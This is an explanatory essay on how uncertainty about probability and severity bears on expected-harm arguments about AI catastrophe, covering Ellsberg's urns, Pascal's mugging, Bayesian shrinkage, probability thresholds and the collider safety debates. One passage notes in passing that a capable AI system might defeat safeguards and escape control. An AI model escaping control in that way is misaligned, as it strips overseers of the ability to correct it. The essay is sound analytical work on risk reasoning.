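# How uncertainty about probability and severity should affect expected-harm arguments about AI

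## Expected harm when the probability and the severity are both uncertain

Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible outcomes. It puts different dangers on one scale, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths and the certainty of five deaths both amount to five expected deaths. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but it does not specify how to combine them.

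An expected-harm argument multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity and concludes from the product that people should do a great deal to prevent the harm, even if it will probably never happen. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, made this argument about AI in 2025. He said that catastrophes such as human extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance of one is "not acceptable", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that all of them die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born.

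Both the probability and the severity in an expected-harm calculation are uncertain. Researchers use p(doom) to mean a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Axios collected estimates from 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton said that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The severity is also uncertain because people mean different things by doom. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future that might leave people alive and even prosperous. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

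People disagree about whether this uncertainty should weaken the argument, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. A sceptic may hold that nobody should act on guesses, and a worried person that ignorance about a danger this large is itself a reason for care. Many decision theorists would tell both of them that a well-made probability already includes the uncertainty, so the argument needs no further adjustment for it.

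### What can be uncertain

Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about what the probability itself is. A forecaster who answers "probably about 0.1%, but it could be as high as 10%" can express this uncertainty as a distribution that gives a weight to each candidate probability. Under ambiguity, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, the evidence does not fix a single probability and may not fix the weights on the candidates either. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model or argument that produced an estimate is correct. For example, a forecaster who has multiplied the probabilities in a chain of steps may suspect that the chain omits a step.

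Risk analysts make a related distinction between randomness and ignorance. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) illustrates it with floods. A river's flow varies by chance from year to year, and the record of past flows is too short to show exactly how it varies. Longer records would remove the ignorance but not the randomness. The Council accepts reporting the result either as a frequency with bounds around it or as one probability distribution that combines randomness and ignorance. The dispute over AI begins with the second method, because the central complaint in Lohn (2026), *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, is that ignorance dominates in AI risk and that a single probability conceals it.

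Discounting for uncertainty is also different from discounting the future. An economist who discounts the future gives a harm less weight because it comes later. At 3% a year, a loss fifty years away counts for a little under a quarter of the same loss today, however certain it is. Discounting for uncertainty would give a harm less weight because nobody knows how likely it is, even if it were due next week.

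### Why only the mean counts in a single choice

Suppose an adviser weighing an AI project thinks there is a 90% chance that the project carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance that it carries a 10% risk. What probability of catastrophe should the adviser use?

Picture 10,000 separate cases like this one. About 9,000 are in the low-risk world and produce 9 catastrophes. The other 1,000 are in the high-risk world and produce 100. That makes 109 catastrophes in 10,000 cases, or 1.09%, which is the mean of the adviser's distribution:

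0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) showed that, in general, logical consistency requires a person who is unsure of a probability to use the mean of its distribution, both for a single occurrence and for any decision that must be made without further information. He treated the unknown probability as a number that the person would adopt at once on learning it. He specifically warned against using the median. In the example the median is 0.1%, so an adviser who reported it would understate the risk by a factor of eleven.

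If the severity is fixed and both go by expected value, an adviser who is sure that the risk is 1.09% should make the same choice as one who gives a 90% chance to a risk of 0.1% and a 10% chance to a risk of 10%. Almost all of the second adviser's 1.09% average comes from the higher risk, so a sceptic could challenge the weight on it. Lowering that weight from 10% to 1% reduces the average to about 0.2%. But the sceptic needs a reason to think the higher risk is less likely, and the adviser's uncertainty isn't one, because the calculation already accounts for it.

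The spread also matters when the same unknown probability applies more than once. In Howard's example of a group of nuclear plants, one failure can sharply raise the probability of a second. If two AI projects share the adviser's unknown risk, the second project's risk is 1.09% before either runs. If the first ends in a catastrophe that leaves survivors, the second project's risk rises to about 9.2%, because the failure is strong evidence for the high-risk world.

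Uncertainty about the probability can also lower the total risk over time. If 0.1% and 10% are yearly risks over fifty years, using their weighted mean of 1.09% every year gives a 42% chance of catastrophe. The correct figure is about 14%. Catastrophe is nearly certain over fifty years if the yearly risk is 10%, but the adviser gives that case only a one-in-ten chance, so it contributes about ten percentage points. The low-risk case adds about four. The adviser therefore has to average the fifty-year probabilities, not the yearly ones. If the decision can wait, the spread between the estimates also indicates how much there may be to learn first.

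### When the severity is uncertain too

Most expected-harm arguments take an average probability, take an average severity and multiply. For a probability p and a severity S that are both uncertain, the correct formula has another term:

E[pS] = E[p] × E[S] + Cov(p, S)

E stands for the mean. Cov(p, S), the covariance of the probability p and the severity S, is positive when p and S tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Multiplying the average probability by the average severity gives the expected harm only when the covariance is zero.

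In the earlier adviser example, severity can differ between the worlds. A disaster from which people recover has a severity of 1, in arbitrary units, and a far worse one has a severity of 100. The table first assigns the worse disaster to the high-risk world, then to the low-risk world.

| Where the worse disaster lies | Low-risk world (90%) | High-risk world (10%) | Product of the averages | True expected harm |
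|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the high-risk world | p = 0.1%, S = 1 | p = 10%, S = 100 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| In the low-risk world | p = 0.1%, S = 100 | p = 10%, S = 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the averages understates the harm more than eightfold in the top row and overstates it nearly tenfold in the bottom row. The adviser is equally unsure about p in both rows, and S takes the same two values. The rows differ in which severity goes with which probability, so the covariance is +0.88 in the top row and −0.88 in the bottom one.

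The swap also changes the average severity, from 10.9 to 90.1, which might account for some of the difference in expected harm. But the link between p and S matters even when both averages are fixed. If p and S each have a 10% chance of being high, expected harm is 1.00 when they are always high together and 0.02 when they never are. Someone who knows both averages exactly but doesn't know how p and S are linked can therefore misjudge expected harm by a factor of almost fifty.

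Risk analysts faced this problem well before AI. The US Department of Homeland Security scored terrorist threats by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula for, among other things, its "failure to adjust for correlations among its components". Two years later the National Research Council judged the formula inadequate for terrorism because the three factors are not independent and a choice that affects one feeds back on the others. The Council rated the department's flood and earthquake models near the state of the art, but noted a similar feedback in flood risk, where better protection draws people to build on the flood plain and so raises the damage when a flood comes.

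The covariance between probability and severity could be positive for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki tie severity to a system's capability, its autonomy, its access to the outside world and the state of the safeguards around it, and each of these plausibly affects the probability too. A system good enough to defeat most safeguards would escape control more often and do more damage afterwards. But the covariance could also be negative, because people prepare hardest for the dangers that look worst, and in most technologies mild failures are far more common than disasters. Nobody has measured it, so anyone who multiplies an average p(doom) by an average severity has assumed, usually without saying so, that the covariance is zero.

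### Risk, ambiguity and the weight of evidence

So far the adviser has assigned definite probabilities, 90% and 10%, to the two worlds. Critics of expected-harm arguments often deny that anyone has such probabilities for AI. The dispute is a century old. According to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Frank Knight in 1921 reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure with numerical probabilities. He held that such probabilities do not apply when the decision-maker has no statistics on the relevant events, cannot calculate the odds in advance, or faces a unique event or a once-and-for-all decision. Human extinction through AI meets all of these conditions.

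The economist Kenneth Arrow criticized Knight's distinction, remarking that Knight's uncertainties behaved surprisingly like ordinary probabilities. Frank Ramsey and later the statistician L. J. Savage made this criticism precise by showing that if a person's preferences among bets are orderly enough, one can infer the probability they assign to any event, whether or not there are statistics on it.

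John Maynard Keynes, also in 1921, located the difference in the amount of evidence behind a probability, which he called its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains his idea with two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other has never been tossed and may have any bias. A reasonable person might say 50% for heads with either coin, but only the tossed coin has much evidence behind its 50%. A defender of single probabilities can correctly answer that weight affects how the person learns, because one more head barely changes the estimate for the tossed coin and changes the other a good deal. But this gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tossed coin, as many people do.

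Lohn applies the same idea to AI, using a die as an example. Three of its six sides are visible, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. One side in six is known to have a star, and as many as four in six could have one. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of a star at one in three. Lohn then shows that a p(doom) of 25% can represent very different states of knowledge. One expert might have evidence amounting to 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against, with no ignorance. Another might have 0.001 for and 0.003 against, also in a ratio of one to three, with the remaining 0.996 being ignorance. A policymaker would want to know which expert gave the estimate. It is harder to say whether the two states of knowledge should lead to different decisions, and Ellsberg's urns are the standard test of that question.

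### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but whichever colour they bet on, most would rather draw from Urn II. No probabilities fit both the preference for red and the preference for black, because if red is more likely from Urn II than from Urn I, black must be less likely.

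In another of his examples, one urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly prefer I (a bet on red) to II (black), and IV (black or yellow) to III (red or yellow). The player knows that the chance of winning is one in three for I and two in three for IV. If the player maximises expected value, preferring I means that they consider red more probable than black. Preferring IV means that they consider black or yellow more probable than red or yellow, and therefore black more probable than red. No set of probabilities is consistent with both preferences.

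It violates Savage's Sure-thing Principle, an axiom under which a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in circumstances where both pay the same. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Apart from yellow, the two choices are identical, so a player who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg put such questions to colleagues but ran no controlled experiment. Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others violated them and, after reflection, chose to keep doing so. By Ellsberg's account, Savage himself was in this second group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later experiments have found the same pattern, but some have found it less common than its fame suggests. The entry also reports a suggestion by the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people may be suspicious of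 the urn bets because, in ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet usually knows something. If this is the whole explanation, we can learn little from the urns about extinction risk, where no opponent has set the odds. Distrust of whoever supplied the risk estimate would be a separate issue.

The main objection to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, is that it violates axioms most people accept on reflection. Ellsberg imagined a critic asking, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" The critic's point was that the estimate already includes the bad cases at their proper weight. Ellsberg answered that he knew how little evidence supported his best estimate. He would rely on it when betting pennies, but when the stakes were important he also wanted to know how badly things might go if the estimate was wrong.

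He turned this into a rule that scores each option as ρ × (its expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (its expected value on the worst reasonable estimate), where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses confidence in the best estimate. With ρ at one quarter, the rule reproduces the common choices in the table. For the adviser's AI project, where the best estimate of the risk is 1.09% and the worst reasonable one is 10%, an adviser with that ρ acts as though the risk were about 7.8%. If the adviser has more confidence in the best estimate, with ρ at three quarters, the figure falls to 3.3%.

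People who appeal to uncertainty to argue against an AI risk usually want the opposite conclusion, but this one depends on the alternative being well understood. Ellsberg noticed that his rule favours the status quo, because familiar courses of action seem to have known odds. That counts against building an unprecedented AI system, but also against an unprecedented ban on one if nobody can say what would be lost.

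Using a range of probabilities instead of a single one can also lead a person to turn down a certain gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. A coin has an unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. A person who judges each bet alone, by its worst possible odds, refuses both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that a rational person has precise probabilities. Critics pointed out that some rules for imprecise probabilities require accepting at least one of the bets. Elga conceded this, though those rules have odd consequences in other problems.

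### Other rules for deciding

Ellsberg's rule has several relatives, and they differ in how much they ask a person to know.

- Maximin expected value means choosing the option whose expected value is best under the least favourable probability in the range, so the adviser would plan for 10% and forget the rest.
- Smooth ambiguity models let a person give extra weight to the unfavourable probabilities without looking only at the worst.
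- Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option, across all models, is smallest.
- Robust decision making starts with the policies: analysts test each one against many possible futures and look for those that do acceptably well in most, without first agreeing on probabilities.
- A person who represents belief by a set of probabilities may find that they rank two options differently, and some theorists then allow either choice.

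### Four things "discount" can mean

People who want to discount an AI risk because of uncertainty may have any of four operations in mind, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

One response to this uncertainty is to lower the estimate. If noisy methods tend to produce inflated figures for exotic dangers, a noisy figure should be moved towards a more ordinary expectation, a correction known as shrinkage. The adjusted figure then replaces the original when probability is multiplied by severity. This adjustment needs a reason to think the true value is probably below the estimate, because noise that is equally likely to understate or exaggerate a danger doesn't change the mean.

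Even if a government gives p(doom) figures no weight because they are wild guesses, as Hinton says, it still has to judge the expected harm when it decides whether to permit the project or stop it, because permitting it makes sense only if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit. Lohn's less drastic proposal is to keep asking experts for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

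Others may accept the estimate but change the decision rule, as Ellsberg did. When a harm has unknown odds and the precaution against it has known drawbacks, his rule and maximin both lead to more prevention than the mean does. Ambiguity about the probability is therefore a weak argument for ignoring AI risk, unless whoever makes it also shows that the effects of the precautions are at least as ambiguous.

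The remaining option is to raise the standard of proof. A legislature might agree that the expected harm is large and still require stronger evidence before it restricts anybody, for the same reasons that a court acquits a defendant who is probably guilty. The effect of a higher standard depends on who has to meet it. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), observed that inside an AI laboratory a p(doom) of 10% "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty", while almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In those industries the maker has to show that the product is safe, and would not get a licence if it could only say that the odds of disaster were unknown.

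## Pascal's mugging and estimates built on thin evidence

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging provides the strongest case for discounting a danger because the evidence for it is thin. A stranger promises an astronomical reward, or threatens an astronomical harm, and asks for a small payment. The claim is almost certainly false. But if the listener gives it any fixed probability above zero, the stranger can name a reward or harm so large that paying has the higher expected value. Most people think paying would be absurd, but they disagree about which part of the calculation is wrong.

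In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis is less probable if the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. Adding a few symbols therefore makes the stranger's story only slightly less probable but vastly increases the number of deaths threatened. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that reasoned this way, because it would lack the common sense to reject the result, and he had no solution to the problem.

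In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal gives this perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal still refuses, because a stranger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. Then the mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal hands over the wallet, because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he values the wallet at one.

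Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to settle on a probability that did not depend on the size of the promise. While the mugger was offering money, Pascal was protected because he assigned lower probabilities to larger offers. An offer of N days is worth N times the probability of getting them, so Pascal is safe from every offer only if that probability keeps falling at least as fast as N rises. Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions is a reason to doubt that it falls that fast.

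Some readers of Yudkowsky's post answered that the threat cancels out, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people after taking the money. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Yudkowsky had already recognized that unless the killings are exactly as likely with payment as without it, the difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3, determines which choice has the higher expected value.

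### Correcting the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, blamed the estimate. His *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) starts by comparing a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score, then 3.66. The same adjustment gives the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

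An estimate of how much good an action will do comes with no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general model. The prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing the estimate, is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is x, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation e. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the result, which is the average of m and x weighted by the inverse of their variances:

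adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this simplifies to x ÷ (1 + e²). An estimate of 100 with an error of 10 becomes 100/101, or about 0.99. With an error of 100 it becomes 100/10,001, or about 0.01.

Karnofsky supposed that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself, since the true value of a claim of X could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger's offer is worth less when he promises more. Assuming instead a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless leaves a value of 0.0001X, which still grows without limit as X grows. Karnofsky objected that such discounts look severe but are far too small.

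This is consistent with Howard's result that only the mean of an uncertain probability matters in a single choice. In a comment on the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that Karnofsky was criticising raw estimates, and that one can accept the criticism and still maximise expected value, correctly calculated. Ord added that he would adjust an estimate upwards if it was below average. For example, if an engineer's rough model puts the risk of a new technology at 0.01% and similar technologies have usually carried a risk of 1%, adjusting the estimate towards 1%, as Karnofsky's method does, raises it.

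### What happens with a fat-tailed prior

The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply to Karnofsky, points out that a normal prior nearly rules out large values before anyone looks at the evidence. A value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean itself. The reply argues that priors this extreme would have led to false predictions in the past, and that nobody's experience justifies them.

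A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but it has fat tails, because its density far from the centre falls only as the inverse square of the distance. The table compares Karnofsky's normal prior with a Cauchy prior centred on 0 that has half its probability between −1 and 1. The estimate is 100 throughout.

| Error in the estimate | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
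|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | about 100 |
| 10 | 0.99 | about 98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 0.95 |

With an error of 10, a person with the normal prior dismisses the estimate, while a person with the Cauchy prior accepts nearly all of it. The bottom row is the mugger's case, where the error is as large as the claim. If the two grow together, the adjusted value under the Cauchy prior stays near 0.95 instead of falling towards zero. Under a prior with a still fatter tail, the adjusted value would rise, and the mugger's argument would work again. So shrinkage stops the mugging only for someone who already has reason to think that enormous effects are extremely rare.

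A defender of Karnofsky can argue that the prior should describe how much better one action is than another, and that actions differ less than one would expect from their descriptions, because ordinary good deeds also have distant effects. This is plausible for charities, but it is harder to apply to the probability that a particular machine destroys something, because there may be no population of similar machines to base the prior on.

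The 2013 reply also warns against counting the prior twice. Karnofsky's formula is for raw estimates, so if the estimator has already allowed for the rarity of large effects, a reader with the same prior should not adjust the figure again. A forecaster who says 5% after considering past predictions of doom that failed has already made some of this adjustment, and a reader who halves the figure because such predictions usually fail is making it again.

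People can also make mistakes in the adjustment itself. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for errors in his calculations of expected value. This protects him from some muggings but not all.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among several estimates creates a bias even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each with an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and picks the highest. On average the winning estimate is 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With thirty such options it would be about 2. The bias arises because the highest estimate is usually one whose error was positive.

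The overestimation persists when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's simulation, when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. They first printed this figure as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007. They recommended a Bayesian adjustment of the same kind as Karnofsky's.

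Someone who surveys thirty possible catastrophes and campaigns against the one with the highest estimated harm should therefore expect that estimate to be too high, though that catastrophe may still be the right one to campaign against. The curse can also make an estimate too low. A company that estimates the risk of several designs and builds the one that looks safest has probably underestimated that design's risk. Correcting for this raises the expected harm, and raises it more when the estimates are noisier.

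### Ignoring very small probabilities

One could instead accept the mugger's arithmetic but refuse to act on probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the approach in 2019, put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

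Monton's threshold would let Pascal keep his wallet, because he gave the mugger's promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is just below the threshold. If he had said 1 in a quadrillion, the promise would have counted in full and he would have had to pay, even though nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose a factory has a 1-in-5,000 chance of exploding next week. This is above Buffon's threshold, so the owner must take it seriously. But the chance that it explodes on Monday is only 1 in 35,000, and the same is true of every other day. An owner who lists the days separately can ignore all seven. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this objection and adds that, below the threshold, a person is indifferent between a small risk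 and a far smaller one, and between the risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a much worse one.

Small risks add up too. If 20,000 drivers each ignore a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing somebody because it is below Buffon's threshold, the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

A more careful rule, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed small share of the probability at each end. Under this rule, how the owner divides the week makes no difference. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the threshold idea, including tail discounting, leads either to the kind of fanatical verdicts it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. Cibinel thinks that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

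### Putting a ceiling on value

A third remedy limits the severity by assuming that additional good things add less and less value, and that the total can never pass a ceiling. The mugger then cannot promise enough to make up for the low probability.

A person might value y years of happy life at y/(100 + y), so that 100 years are worth 0.5 and no number of years is worth more than 1. If the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, any offer is worth at most one ten-quadrillionth to this person. A single happy day is worth far more, about 0.00003, so this person keeps the wallet.

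Many people find it natural to think that there is a limit to how good their own lives can be. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find a limit much less plausible for other goods, and least plausible for harms, because further years of suffering "do not seem to diminish in their badness". If there were a limit to how bad harm can be, making a catastrophe a thousand times larger would hardly matter once its badness was close to that limit.

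A ceiling has to be low to affect the ordinary argument about extinction. If the ceiling is equivalent to a trillion deaths, the deaths of everyone alive now can count at almost full weight, so Bengio's argument about a 1% chance hardly changes. The ceiling has more effect on arguments that count the trillions of people who might live later.

### What each way out costs

All three remedies have awkward consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this is unavoidable. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers further exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like an excellent bargain. After 50,000 of them, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies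 that night.

Shrinkage doesn't help here because the probabilities are given in the example, so there are no estimates to shrink. The remaining choices are all about values and decision rules.

- A reckless theory endorses every exchange. It ranks a tiny enough chance of a large enough gain above any certain good.
- On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, justifies a slight fall in its probability.
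- A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the previous one without ranking the last above the first.

The person with the ceiling of 1 is timid. They accept the first five exchanges but refuse the sixth, which would turn 100,000 years into a million for an extra risk of 0.1%. Beckstead and Thomas prove that someone who maximises expected value is reckless exactly when they place no upper limit on value.

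Philosophers also call recklessness fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it for harms as well as benefits. For harms, it is the view that, however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatic would accept any certain catastrophe to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently larger one.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that we should accept this. Harris's summary of the paper describes a choice between two charities. With £1,500, one will probably save a life by distributing mosquito nets. The other wants to simulate human brains so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. This is probably physically impossible, but the payoff would be so vast that the project has the higher expected value. Choosing it seems mad, but Wilkinson argues that refusing it leads to problems of its own. Anyone who refuses must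 turn down a trade like the devil's at some point in the series. Their choices can also depend on remote events that nobody can affect. For example, if there is a ceiling on the total good in history, saving a million people today is worth less if the ancient Egyptians were happy. They may also know that they would rank two gambles a certain way whatever they learned about Egypt, yet rank them differently before learning it.

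Recklessness also has problems. In the St Petersburg game, the prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, which gives an infinite expected value. A reckless player who values prizes without limit would swap any prize they had won for another turn, even though every possible prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is clearly better than another, even for people who reject expected value. It also leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward that is certain. Someone who is unsure about reckless theories, but gives them a little credence and weighs theories by expected utility, becomes reckless too.

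There is no agreed solution to Pascal's mugging, and every available way of resisting the mugger requires giving up something substantial. Kokotajlo (2018) warns in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find grounds for dismissing attempts to safeguard the long-term future that would not also justify dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

### Is the probability tiny, and is the chance of making a difference tiny?

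Whether these problems apply to a real danger depends on the probability of the disaster and the probability that a particular decision prevents it. People often confuse the two. Both are tiny in the mugger's story, but in other cases they can differ greatly from each other.

The probability of an asteroid disaster is small, but work to prevent one has a good chance of making a difference. According to the reply to Karnofsky, an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, which gives a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction per century. Buffon would have ignored a probability this small, but it rests on physical evidence, and a search of the sky can find most such asteroids in time to act. By the same estimate, a programme costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent collision. If ten billion lives are at stake, that is about $10,000 per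 expected life saved, without counting future generations.

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. Rather than claiming magic powers, the stranger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. The danger to humanity may be considerable, but the chance that the pint matters is tiny.

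Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, uses the same distinction to defend longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. She argues that people can ignore tiny probabilities, and so escape the mugger, without abandoning longtermism. Critics might say that the probability of extinction, of enormous future populations, or of any one person preventing extinction is too small to count. The first claim is factual, and for AI it needs evidence, because published estimates such as Hinton's 10% to 20% are far above every threshold that Buffon, Condorcet or Monton proposed. Even if we leave out the most enormous future populations, the stakes for people alive now and their near descendants are still very large.

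The claim about one person's chance is the most serious. If a donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, it saves 0.8 expected lives among the 8 billion now alive. The donor would ignore that chance under Buffon's threshold. Yet ten million such donations would together lower the probability by 1 in 1,000, so whether the chance is negligible depends on whether we consider the donations one at a time or together. The estimate is also weak, because hardly anyone could say whether the true figure is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10 trillion. A donor who compares many charities and picks the highest figure is likely to pick an overestimate, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

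A government deciding whether to permit the adviser's AI project is in a different position. The adviser put the risk of catastrophe at 1.09%. If refusing a licence would stop the project, the decision changes the probability of catastrophe by that full amount, so it does not resemble Pascal's mugging. If another company would build the same system a few months later, refusal might change the probability very little, even though the danger is just as great.

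## Whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth

In 1999, and again in 2008, physicists had to explain why a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. The probabilities they discussed were as small as some of those in Pascal's mugging, but they came from detailed scientific arguments, and leaving the collider off would have eliminated the risk. It was hard to know how far to trust a very small probability when the argument behind it might be wrong.

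### The cosmic-ray argument

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *Scientific American* that it might produce strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. Wilczek thought a disaster "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the media, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. The fear was that a negatively charged strangelet would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

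Wilczek then helped Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write Brookhaven's safety review. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* listed four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, they would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make one. The team thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei have collided on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon. Brookhaven planned about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions at RHIC.

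This comparison has a gap, because the nuclei at RHIC met head-on and could produce a strangelet almost at rest, while a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and probably break up. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space, which can leave slow products. Slow strangelets would drift into the gas that forms stars and later make those stars explode. Dar and colleagues used the number of observed supernovae to calculate that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 in a billion per year of running. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

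### What a small limit still allows

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that this does not follow. A limit of 2 in a billion a year allows one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the limit was 2 in 100 million, which Kent multiplied by a world population of 6 billion to get 120 expected deaths. He thought nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

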